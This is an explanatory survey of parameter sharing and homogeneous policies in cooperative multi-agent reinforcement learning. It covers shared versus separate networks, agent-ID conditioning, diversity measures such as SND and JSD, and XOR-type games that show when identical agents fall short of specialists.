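# Parameter sharing and homogeneous policies in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

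## What it means for a team to share one policy

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this to a team whose members all receive the same reward, such as a robot swarm, the traffic signals of a district, or one side in a video game. Each agent needs a policy, a rule that turns what it has seen into an action or into probabilities over actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and very often all the agents on a team use the same network, with one set of weights.

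Teams that share one policy can still divide their work. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2. Five copies of one network, each with the same weights (about 159 million), controlled five heroes with different abilities. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see, so the copies also received nearly identical input. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions two games to none, which would have been unlikely if all five heroes had done the same thing. The copies could act differently because each kept its own memory and received an input indicating which hero it controlled.

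Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight pursuers with one network to trap 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16 × 16 grid. Catching an evader takes four pursuers, one on each side. Where more than four pursuers met, they split into teams of four, although the training never assigned them to teams. Each pursuer's input included an index number, which could in principle settle who goes where. But the pursuers' positions keep changing, so how they divide up presumably depends mostly on what each one sees around it.

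### The problem in symbols

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it with nine components. The model has a set $\mathbb{I}$ of $n$ agents and a set $\mathbb{S}$ of world states. At each step, agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its set $\mathbb{A}_i$, and the agents' choices together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ gives the probability that the world then moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the single reward that the whole team receives. Each agent then gets a private observation $o_i$ from its set $\mathbb{O}_i$, with probabilities given by $O$. The horizon $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards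 count for less.

No agent sees the state itself. What agent $i$ has to go on is its history $h_i$, the record of its own past actions and observations, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The joint policy, all the agents' policies taken together, is a product:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

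The product form means that the agents draw their actions independently once the histories are fixed, so agent 1 cannot base its action on the one agent 2 has drawn. The aim is to find the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ that maximizes the expected total discounted reward, $J(\boldsymbol{\pi})$.

Requiring all agents to use one policy adds the constraint $\pi_1 = \dots = \pi_n = \pi$, so the joint policy becomes $(\pi, \dots, \pi)$, as Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) write it in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. This greatly reduces the number of joint policies to search. For example, an agent with two actions and three possible histories has $2^3 = 8$ deterministic policies. A team of ten such agents has $8^{10}$ deterministic joint policies, a little over a billion, but only eight if all the agents must use the same policy. Those eight may not include the best joint policy.

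Most methods use centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, the learning algorithm may use anything a simulator can supply, such as the true state or the teammates' actions, but afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. Part of the motivation is that when agents learn separately, each treating the others as part of the environment, that environment changes whenever a teammate updates its policy. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE and counts under it any information or coordination in learning that the agents will lack when they act. By that standard, sharing weights is already a form of centralised training, since the agents have to learn through a common network. They can still act without that link because each agent carries its own copy of the network.

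### How one network learns from many agents

Gupta and colleagues adapted trust region policy optimisation, a single-agent algorithm that limits how far a policy may move in one update. Every agent runs the same weights, $\theta$, on its own observations and samples its own actions. For each step of each agent's trajectory, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which is how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average choice in that situation. It then combines all the agents' steps into one batch (at most 24,000 time steps in their experiments) and computes a single change to $\theta$, which every agent uses in the next round. What one pursuer experiences in a corner can therefore change how all eight pursuers act in similar corners.

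The gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, makes this precise. Let separate policies have separate weights $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_n$. Amato gives the update for agent $i$ as

$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \mathbf{Q}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \right]$$

where $\mathbf{Q}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ is the return the team can expect after taking joint action $\mathbf{a}$. In words: when things went well for the team, make the action that agent $i$ took more likely. Only agent $i$'s weights move. Now set all the $\psi_i$ equal to one $\theta$. The logarithm of the product above is a sum, so the gradient becomes

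$$\nabla_{\theta} J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \mathbf{Q}^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid h_i) \right]$$

The pooled gradient is the sum of the $n$ agents' individual gradients, and it updates the shared weights. Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use the equivalent for deterministic policies and divide the sum by $n$, which only rescales the step. In one of their variants, each update uses a single agent picked at random, which gives a noisier estimate of the same average.

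A toy case shows how much the two updates can differ. Two agents have identical histories, and each must go left or right. Each goes left with probability one half, and a policy's only parameter is the log-odds of going left. On one attempt agent 1 goes left, agent 2 goes right, and the team earns a reward of 1. With separate policies, the gradient is +½ for agent 1's parameter and −½ for agent 2's, so the pair becomes more likely to repeat the successful actions. With one policy, both gradients apply to the same parameter and cancel, so the team learns nothing from its success. If the agents' inputs had differed, through their observations or through a label, the two terms might not have cancelled.

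### Three arrangements and what they cost

The literature mostly compares three set-ups, and the names used here follow *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021). A shared policy in the strict sense is one network that every agent runs on its own observations, with no label identifying which agent is acting. An ID-conditioned shared policy adds such a label, typically a "one-hot" list with a 1 in the agent's own position and 0 elsewhere. With separate policies, each agent has its own network, and the networks have no weights in common.

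For a sense of scale, take the network that Gupta and colleagues used in a task where agents hunt moving food. It has 212 inputs, hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units, and two outputs. Counting one bias per unit, that makes 21,300 + 5,050 + 1,275 + 52 = 27,677 weights. A team of ten then needs the following:

| Arrangement | Name in the papers | Agent $i$'s policy | Weights for ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
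| Shared policy | FuPS | $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)$ | 27,677 |
| ID-conditioned shared policy | FuPS+id | $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i, i)$ | 28,677 |
| Separate policies | NoPS | $\pi_{\psi_i}(a_i \mid h_i)$ | 276,770 |

The label adds 1,000 weights, because each of its ten inputs connects to all 100 units in the first layer. A quarter of a million weights is tiny by current standards, too few to decide between sharing a policy and training separate ones. At the size of OpenAI Five, the choice is between training 159 million weights for one shared policy and 795 million for five separate ones.

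Results are hard to compare because papers use the phrase "parameter sharing" inconsistently. It often refers to the version with the agent label, without the paper saying so. Gupta and colleagues use it that way, and so does *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which treats the agent's index as part of the technique. The phrase also may or may not cover the critic, a second network that estimates values during training and isn't used afterwards. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports experiments that share both networks. Chu and Ye also tried one policy network with a different critic for each agent. Whether agents share a critic can change how well the team learns, but not which policies it could end up with.

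"Homogeneous" also has several definitions. In the PPO experiments it means that agents have identical observation and action spaces. Zhong and colleagues also require that the agents play similar roles, where a role is a stable pattern of behaviour that one agent keeps to and its teammates do not. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) uses the strictest of the three definitions, which requires that reordering the agents leave the game unchanged. A medic and a rifleman with the same observation and action spaces are homogeneous under the PPO definition but not under this one.

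### Where the practice comes from

Policy sharing is older than deep learning. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) had two hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid, using learned tables of action values. In one condition, both hunters used and updated the same table. One hunter kept the table, and the other sent it what it sensed and received an action back. The pair converged much faster than two independent hunters and reached the same final performance. Tan also noted that only homogeneous agents can share a policy this way, though hunters with different ranges of vision can still exchange records of their hunts.

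*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) trained one network for all the agents on a team, with each agent's index as an input. Sharing sped up learning in one of its tasks, a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch. Terry and colleagues credit two 2017 papers, by Gupta's group and by Chu and Ye, with bringing parameter sharing into cooperative deep reinforcement learning, but 2016 looks like the better date for both the shared network and the index input.

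Sharing has since become a default that authors often mention only in passing. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) trains five game characters through one policy with an agent label, largely to save computation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a whole population uses one network, which learns from a common store of experience. But *CocoRNA* (2026), on agents that design RNA molecules together, starts from separate policies and tests a shared one as a variation, which did slightly worse.

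### Same weights, same policy, same behaviour

Much of the confusion about sharing comes from mixing up weights, policies and behaviour. Weights are the numbers inside a network. A policy is the function from histories to action probabilities that those numbers produce. Behaviour is what an agent does during a task. A team has neural heterogeneity if its members' networks have different weights, and behavioural heterogeneity if its members act differently, but neither guarantees the other.

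Agents that share weights can still have different policies when the network takes an agent label as input. The policies $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, 1)$ and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, 2)$ come from one network but can differ on every history $h$. Terry and colleagues prove that, with labels, a single policy can represent any collection of individual ones.

Agents can also have the same policy and behave differently. Foerster and colleagues explain that the agents receive different observations, so their networks' internal memories diverge, and their actions can too. Chu and Ye make the same point about deterministic policies without memory, under which two agents need to act alike only when their observations are the same. If the policy is stochastic, two agents with the same history have the same action probabilities but can still draw different actions.

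Separate networks can also learn the same function. Zhong and colleagues consider this an advantage of separate policies, since training can make them identical when that is best. A team with ten networks may therefore consist of ten generalists, each doing every part of the task.

Christianos and colleagues go too far when they write that full sharing without a label "does not allow agents to ever develop any differences in their behaviour". This is false in general, for the reasons Foerster's group had given five years earlier, but it is much closer to the truth in the task that Christianos and colleagues built to test it. In that task, each agent has a colour and must travel to the landmark of that colour, but it cannot see its own colour or anyone else's. Agents standing in different places could still move in different directions. Without a label, however, they cannot learn to sort themselves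 by colour, because the network gives the same action probabilities to two agents of different colours with the same history.

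## How one network makes agents behave differently

Randomly sampling actions can make two agents with the same history act differently, but it seldom produces a lasting division of labour, because an agent without memory samples again at every step. Most differences in behaviour come from differences in the agents' inputs.

### Two robots and two landmarks

Two robots stand on a line at positions 1 and 4, with landmarks at 0 and 5. The team needs one robot at each landmark. Both robots follow the same rule, which is to go to the nearest landmark. The robot at 1 therefore goes left and the robot at 4 goes right, so they cover both landmarks even though the rule does not include roles.

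If both robots are at 2.5, each is equally far from both landmarks. Any fixed tie-break, such as "go left", applies to both robots and sends them to the same landmark. If each robot tossed a coin instead, they would separate only half the time.

Robots at 1 and 2 also fail under this rule, since both are nearest to 0. But their positions differ, so a better rule can separate them if each robot sees the other. The robot further left takes the left landmark. An agent ID separates the robots even when both are at 2.5, but a rule that uses only the ID can make them travel further than necessary. If robot 1 always takes the left landmark and starts at 4, with robot 2 at 1, the two pass each other and travel 8 in total instead of 2. A network that receives the positions as well as the ID can sort the robots by position and use the ID only for ties.

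| Input | Rule | Robots at 1 and 4 | Robots at 1 and 2 | Both at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | Go to the nearest landmark | Split, total travel 2 | Both go to 0 | Both go to the same landmark |
| Both positions | The robot further left takes 0 | Split, 2 | Split, 4 | Both go to the same landmark |
| Agent ID | Robot 1 takes 0, robot 2 takes 5 | Split, 2 or 8 | Split, 4 or 6 | Split, 5 |
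| Both positions and ID | The robot further left takes 0, and robot 1 takes it in a tie | Split, 2 | Split, 4 | Split, 5 |

Inputs other than an ID can also make agents act differently. A unit type works like an ID when the types differ, so a scout and a carrier at 2.5 can choose different actions, but type can't distinguish two carriers. Memory helps when the robots have different histories. If one robot reached 2.5 from the left and the other from the right, the rule "go back the way you came" sends them in opposite directions. Messages let an agent act on what a teammate has seen, but two robots with identical histories would send each other the same message and still act alike unless the sender added something random.

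### Why an ID is always enough in principle

The ID row of the table is a small case of a general result. Terry and colleagues prove it in two steps. Let $\Omega_i$ be the set of observations that agent $i$ can ever receive, and suppose that no observation belongs to more than one agent's set. Then for any separate policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ there is a single policy $\pi$ that gives every agent exactly the action probabilities of its own policy. The proof builds $\pi$ directly:

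1. Take any observation $\omega$. Because the sets do not overlap, exactly one agent can receive it. Call that agent $k(\omega)$.
2. Define $\pi(a \mid \omega) = \pi_{k(\omega)}(a \mid \omega)$ for every action $a$ open to that agent, and 0 for all other actions.
3. When agent $i$ acts, its observation lies in $\Omega_i$, so $k(\omega) = i$ and $\pi(a \mid \omega) = \pi_i(a \mid \omega)$. The same holds for every agent.

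The lemma as printed requires only that the sets be unequal, but the proof needs them to be disjoint. For example, {A, B} and {B, C} are unequal, yet both agents can receive B. If $\pi_1$ goes left on B and $\pi_2$ goes right, no single policy matches both.

Most games don't meet that condition, but adding agent IDs makes any game meet it. We replace each observation $\omega$ of agent $i$ with the pair $(\omega, i)$, so no two agents can receive the same pair. The rest of the game is unchanged, since each of an agent's old observations corresponds to exactly one pair, which arrives with the same probability. The lemma therefore applies. The two robots at 2.5 receive (2.5, 1) and (2.5, 2), and a single policy can go left on one and right on the other. The argument also holds for policies with memory, because every entry in an agent's history now contains its ID.

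If the separate policies are optimal, the single policy built from them is equally good. Terry and colleagues describe this as "convergence to optimal policies", which overstates the result. The construction copies optimal policies that are already known into one function. It contains no learning algorithm, so it does not show that training will find such a policy. It also allows $\pi$ to be any function, while a real network has a fixed size. The ID-conditioned network of 28,677 weights described earlier could not in general reproduce ten unrelated networks of 27,677 weights each.

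Experiments by Terry and colleagues suggest that training depends on details the theorem doesn't cover. When observations are images, a programmer has to write each agent's ID into the picture, for example by adding a layer that is all black or all white, or by inverting the colours for some agents. In principle, any method that marks every agent distinctly should work. The team tried four methods in five games, tuning the training settings for each game, and only two, which were similar, seemed to work consistently.

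### Agents that sort themselves by what they observe

Agents that share a network can often behave differently without an ID. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, changed what agents could observe while keeping their weights identical. Two agents move in a plane with two goals, and each agent observes the goals' positions relative to itself. An agent's score on a goal runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how close it is to that goal compared with the other goal. Each goal counts the higher of the two agents' scores, and the team's reward is the lower of the two resulting numbers.

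The goals are landmarks at 0 and 5, and a robot at position $x$ scores $1 - x/5$ on the left one and $x/5$ on the right one. The team scores 1 if one robot stops at each landmark and 0.5 if both stop at 2.5. If both go to the same landmark, the other landmark scores 0 and so does the team. The midpoint is a safe choice for agents that cannot see each other, and the shared policy learned to steer both agents there. Separate policies learned to send the agents to different goals, and they beat the shared policy by an average of 0.21 over nine training runs. This is less than the 0.5 gap in the idealised case, presumably in part because the agents need time to reach their goals.

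Amir and colleagues then gave each agent a sensor that detects teammates within a certain radius, and raised the radius from 0 to 0.35. The advantage of separate policies shrank as the radius grew, and they report that it disappears once observations are rich enough. Agents sharing a policy still had identical weights, but they could now sense each other and head for different goals. The researchers used only four training runs per setting, which they considered sufficient because earlier work had already established the effect.

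Amir and colleagues call this advantage the heterogeneity gain. In their theory, it is the best reward of a team whose agents can behave differently minus the best reward of a team whose agents must behave identically. The sensor changes the measured gap between separate policies and a shared one, because sharing weights no longer forces the two agents to behave alike, but it does not change the heterogeneity gain.

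### When the difference is hard to read

*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) uses the term "behavioural typing" for the way a shared policy tells agents apart. Typing is explicit when the agents receive an ID and inferred when the policy has to rely on ordinary observations. The paper compares a shared policy without an ID, called GPPO, with a separate policy of the same design for each robot, called HetGPPO. In both, neighbouring robots exchange messages as they act.

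Their simplest task has two robots of different mass on a line. The team gains reward for a high top speed and loses reward for using energy, so the light robot should move and the heavy one should stay still. Neither robot observes mass, so from a standstill the shared policy makes both apply the same force, but the light one picks up speed faster. (With masses of 1 and 2 kg and a force of 2 newtons, they would be moving at 2 and 1 metres per second after one second.) Their observations then differ, and the policy can have the faster robot keep applying force while the slower one stops. The shared policy learned to do this and performed as well as the separate policies.

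The solution is fragile because it depends on which robot appears to be faster. When Bettini and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.3 to the observations, the heavy robot sometimes moved. The separate policies were unaffected, since each robot could do its job without looking at the speeds.

A second task used two physically identical robots at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, each in front of the other's goal. The corridor has room for only one robot at a time, except at two recesses in the middle, so one robot has to give way. Separate policies learned to do this within 20 training iterations (4,000 practice episodes), while the shared policy needed about 300 (60,000 episodes). After training, both kinds of policy finished every simulated run within 15 seconds.

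On real wheeled robots, the shared policy finished only five of ten runs within the 60-second limit, while the separate policies did as well as in simulation. The robots observed only positions and velocities. In the middle of the corridor, a robot's position is the same whether it is on its way in or out, so the shared policy had to use velocity to decide which robot should give way. Velocity estimates on real hardware are noisy, and this policy had no memory, so the robots kept swapping roles. A separate policy avoids this because its weights can encode which way its robot needs to go.

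Sometimes the observations don't reveal how the agents differ. In another task, a large and a small robot must carry a rigid bar through a wall with one large gap and one small gap. The observations did not include the robots' sizes, and size, unlike mass, did not affect what they observed. The shared policy never got the pair through, while separate policies learned to match each robot to its gap. By Terry's lemma, one network could represent the solution if it also received each robot's size, but Bettini and colleagues did not test this.

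Training without noise only partly explains the fragility. In a version with identical robots and an off-centre load, Bettini and colleagues added noise during training as well. At a noise level of 0.2, separate policies still succeeded more than 80% of the time and the shared policy less than 40%. An explicit ID would remove the need to infer roles from noisy sensors, but Bettini and colleagues cite results from Christianos's group in which ID-conditioned policies did worse as the number of types grew, even when the network had enough weights.

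### Identical robots that keep their roles

Roles that depend on observations can still be very stable. In *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots*, Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2003) evolved a neural network to control three robots, each about 17 cm square, whose only input came from four infrared sensors. The robots had to travel a metre as a group from random starting positions without colliding or losing contact. The evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and mutates the best candidates, scored each network by putting it in all three robots. The best network succeeded in all 100 trials on the real robots.

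The robots travel in a line, with the leader driving backwards so that it faces the middle robot. They settle who goes where through a few simple reactions:

- A robot that senses nothing drives in a small clockwise circle.
- Infrared light on its front sensors makes it turn towards the source.
- Light on its rear sensors makes it circle more tightly.

Eventually two robots meet face to face and begin responding to each other's movements. They stay roughly in place until the third robot comes up behind one of them. The robot it approached becomes the middle of the line and drives forward, its partner leads in reverse, and the third robot follows.

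Quinn and colleagues then removed the rear robot, and the other two kept facing each other but stopped travelling. When they instead picked up the middle robot and turned it round, the line set off in the opposite direction, and the robots at the two ends swapped roles. A robot's role depended on its place in the line, not on anything lasting in its controller, and each robot's behaviour helped to keep the line together. Random starting positions made the robots differ at first, and their reactions to each other made the difference last. In *Evolving mobile robots able to display collective behaviour*, Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi report that simulated robots with identical controllers also served different functions in the group depending on the circumstances, which they call "situated specialization".

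Two differences may explain why Quinn's robots coped so much better with the real world than the corridor robots did. Quinn's evolved networks had short-term memory, and the simulation varied the sensors, motors and noise from trial to trial, so a network that relied on precise readings would have scored badly. But the tasks and training methods also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

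### Measuring the difference

The two main ways to measure how differently agents behave are comparing what they would do in the same situation and comparing what they actually did. These can give opposite results.

System Neural Diversity, or SND, belongs to the "would do" kind. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, run the team for a number of episodes and collect the observations that all the agents received in a set $\mathcal{B}$. They then feed every observation to every agent's policy and compare the resulting action distributions:

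$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{B}} W_2\big(\pi_i(o), \pi_j(o)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

Here $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves of equal width, it is the distance between their centres. SND is the average of $d$ over all pairs of agents. It is zero when all the policies are the same and has no upper limit.

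In a navigation task, each agent had its own policy and an assigned goal to reach. Two agents with different goals had an SND of 1.49. With four agents, two per goal, only four of the six pairs combine agents with different goals, so SND should fall to about $\tfrac{4}{6} \times 1.49 = 0.99$. The measured value was 0.98. When all four agents had the same goal, SND fell to nearly zero, although the team earned as much reward as it did with four different goals. A team's reward therefore may not show how diverse its behaviour is.

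*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distance but weights each input by how often it occurs. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because Bettini's sample comes from actual episodes, where common observations already appear more often.

Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, can compare what the agents did. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, apply it to pairs of agents in the cooking game Overcooked. They count how often each agent performs seven actions, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and turn the counts into two lists of proportions, $P_1$ and $P_2$. With $M$ as the average of the two lists,

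$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a P_1(a) \log_2 \frac{P_1(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a P_2(a) \log_2 \frac{P_2(a)}{M(a)}$$

The score is 0 when both agents divide their actions in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no action in common. It can be low even when the agents behave quite differently. If one cook spends 75% of its actions on onions and 25% on serving, and the other does the reverse, the score is only 0.19. Mieczkowski and colleagues classify a pair as specialists from 0.5 upwards, which in this example requires each cook to spend roughly 90% of its actions on its main task.

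The two measures give opposite results for the robots at 1 and 4. One always steps left and the other always steps right, so JSD is 1, but SND is 0 because either robot would go left from position 1 and right from position 4. SND is always 0 for agents that share a policy without an ID, however differently they act. JSD can also be 0 when SND is high. Suppose two agents with separate policies each receive observations A and B equally often. Agent 1 steps left on A and right on B, and agent 2 does the opposite. SND is high because they act differently on every observation, but JSD is 0 because each goes left half the time.

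When a shared policy takes an agent ID as input, its SND score depends on whether the researcher treats the ID as part of the observation. If so, all the agents run the same function and the score is zero. If not, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o, 1)$ and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o, 2)$ count as two policies that receive the same $o$, and the score can be well above zero. Published SND values for ID-conditioned policies mean little unless the researchers explain which version they used.

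SND is therefore unsuitable for finding out whether agents that share a policy have divided the work. JSD can detect a division only if the agents take actions in different proportions. Two cooks who each make complete soups at opposite ends of a kitchen score 0, as do two pursuers who make the same moves in different parts of a grid. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (Hu, Xie et al., 2022) defines role diversity by the agents' actions, trajectories and contributions to the team. A measure based on trajectories could detect that the two cooks work in different places.

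## When identical agents can match specialists and when they cannot

Agents that share a policy can divide their work and still earn less than specialists would, by an amount that depends on the task. The clearest case is the XOR game, which Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) use to examine policy sharing in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each choose action 0 or action 1, once and simultaneously, with nothing to observe. The team earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match.

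### Why two identical agents earn at most half

In this game a shared policy is a single number, the probability $p$ of choosing action 0. The agents draw independently, so the expected reward is

$$J(p) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The squared term is never negative, so a shared policy gets an expected reward of at most ½, which it reaches only by choosing each action with probability ½. Separate policies can get a reward of 1 if one agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1. A shared policy conditioned on agent ID can do the same.

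If each agent on a team may have its own strategy, some deterministic set of strategies is always as good as any random one. Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023), in *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, use the XOR game to show that this is no longer true when all agents must use the same strategy. In their version, the team receives a penalty of 1 if the agents choose the same action. Every deterministic shared strategy gives a penalty of 1, while having each agent toss its own fair coin gives an expected penalty of ½.

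This matters in practice because researchers often sample actions during training and then, for testing, have each agent take its most probable action. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tried seven existing methods on the XOR game. Six of them succeeded half the time when the agents sampled and never when the agents took their most probable action. (The seventh has its agents act one after another.)

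Separate policies can find the solution through ordinary training. Suppose agent 1 chooses 0 with probability $p$ and agent 2 chooses 0 with probability $q$. The expected reward is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, with slope $1-2q$ in $p$ and $1-2p$ in $q$. Both slopes are zero at $p = q = ½$, so training could stall there. But if random variation in the samples pushes $q$ slightly below ½, $p$ starts to rise, which pushes $q$ down further, and the agents end up with opposite fixed actions. Fu and colleagues' convergence theorem for separate policies relies on this tendency of noisy gradient steps to escape such points.

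### What happens in larger teams

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for any even number $n$ of agents. The team earns 1 if agents $1$ to $n/2$ all play 0 and the rest all play 1, or the other way round. Every other combination earns 0. If each agent plays 0 with probability $\theta$, each of the two winning combinations has probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, so

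$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} \le 2 \cdot 2^{-n/2} \cdot 2^{-n/2} = 2^{1-n}$$

The maximum is again at $\theta = ½$. Separate policies earn 1, while the best shared policy earns 1/8 with four agents and 1/512 with ten.

The factor of 2 has caused some confusion. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, describe the game as having one winning combination, in which the first half of the agents play 0 and the second half play 1, but give the best shared policy's value as $1/2^{N-1}$ for $N$ agents. With one winning combination, that value would be $1/2^N$. The original proposition by Kuba and colleagues and the restatement by Zhong and colleagues both have two winning combinations, so $1/2^{N-1}$ is correct for the original game.

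People often cite this result, correctly, as proof that sharing can be exponentially worse, but the exponential loss comes from a peculiar feature of the reward. A particular half of the team must play 0, and the agents cannot tell which half they are in. If any even split counted, the best shared policy would succeed with probability $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$, which is about a quarter for ten agents.

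The table compares this with two other ways a team might have to split. Fu and colleagues' permutation game has as many actions as agents, and the team earns 1 only if every agent chooses a different action. The best shared policy chooses uniformly and succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$. In the last row, exactly one agent must volunteer, and the best shared policy has each agent do so with probability $1/n$.

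| The team earns 1 if | Best shared policy | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents choose different actions | $n!/n^n$ | 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.0004 |
| One fixed half plays 0 and the other plays 1, or the reverse | $2^{1-n}$ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| Any half plays 0 and the rest play 1 | $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$ | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.246 |
| Exactly one agent plays 0 | $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$ | 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.387 |

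All four games are the XOR game with two agents, but they soon differ as more agents are added. Choosing a single leader stays feasible with any number of agents, since the success probability in the last row never falls below $1/e$, or about 0.37. With many agents, random choice alone will almost never give every agent a different job.

### Several attempts instead of one

All of these games last one step, so agents that clash cannot try again. Suppose instead that two agents play XOR ten times and earn 1 for each round in which they choose different actions. A shared policy without memory earns at most ½ per round on average, or 5 in total.

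Now let each agent remember its last action and whether the team earned the reward. Both follow the same rule: after a success, repeat your action, and after a failure, toss a coin. Once the agents differ, each keeps its action and they differ in every later round. The chance that they have still not differed after round $t$ is $2^{-t}$, so the expected number of failed rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} 2^{-t} = 1 - 2^{-10} \approx 0.999$$

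The team earns about 9.0 out of 10, while specialists earn 10. No shared policy can do better with this information, because the agents have identical histories until they first differ, and the XOR ceiling of ½ applies to each round until then. The expected loss stays just under one round however long the game lasts, so it is about 10% of a ten-round game and about 1% of a hundred-round game. When identical agents in the same situation come to act differently, this is called symmetry breaking. Here the difference lasts, so each agent keeps its role from then on, though which agent gets which role is random.

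The rule works only if each agent observes the right things:

| What each agent knows about earlier rounds | Best shared policy over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Its own actions only | 5 |
| The reward only | 5 |
| A list of both agents' actions, but not which was its own | 5 |
| Its own actions and the reward | 9.0 |
| Its own actions and its teammate's | 9.0 |

To keep taking different actions, each agent needs to know both that their actions differ and which one it took. An agent that knows only its own actions can't tell whether its teammate chose the same ones. Agents that know only the reward, or only an unlabelled list of actions, always have identical inputs, so neither can tell which action to keep.

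Identical agents can sometimes use their memory of old local states to choose different actions. Sudhakara and Nayyar study agents that each have a private local state and see a common record of all past actions. These agents can forget their old local states without doing worse if they may use different strategies, but forgetting can hurt them if they must use the same one. Suppose each agent's local state in round 1 is a private coin flip, which it plays as its action, and round 2 is the XOR game, in which two agents succeed by choosing different actions. If the record shows a 0 and a 1, an agent that remembers its flip knows which action was its own and can repeat it. Overall, the pair succeeds with probability ¾, compared with ½ if the agents forget their flips.

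An agent's state can also record its past actions, so the agent does not have to remember them. *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (2024) gives a two-step example in which two agents start in the same state and each agent's action becomes its next state, so each can tell its last action from its current state. The best symmetric policy randomises evenly and has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, the same sum as two rounds of the game above.

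Repetition helps less when success is rare and the reward is the only feedback. Ten agents choosing actions by coin toss in Kuba's game would need 512 rounds on average to find a winning combination. Agents could coordinate much faster if they could see partial progress. In a repeated permutation game, for example, an agent that saw no one else had chosen its action could keep that action while the others tried again.

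### Two agents and one bridge

Fu and colleagues built a small grid world, called Bridge, that works like the XOR game played over many steps. Two agents start at opposite corners, and each has to reach the other's starting point. The only route is a bridge one cell wide. Agents can't share a cell or swap places, so one has to step aside while the other crosses. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal.

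Over three training runs, separate policies and a shared policy conditioned on agent IDs both averaged −0.48, the best possible score. A shared policy without IDs averaged −0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its penalty was a third larger, but still much smaller than if the agents had blocked each other forever. Presumably the two agents act randomly near the bridge until one gets ahead, after which the shared policy can choose different actions for them because their positions differ.

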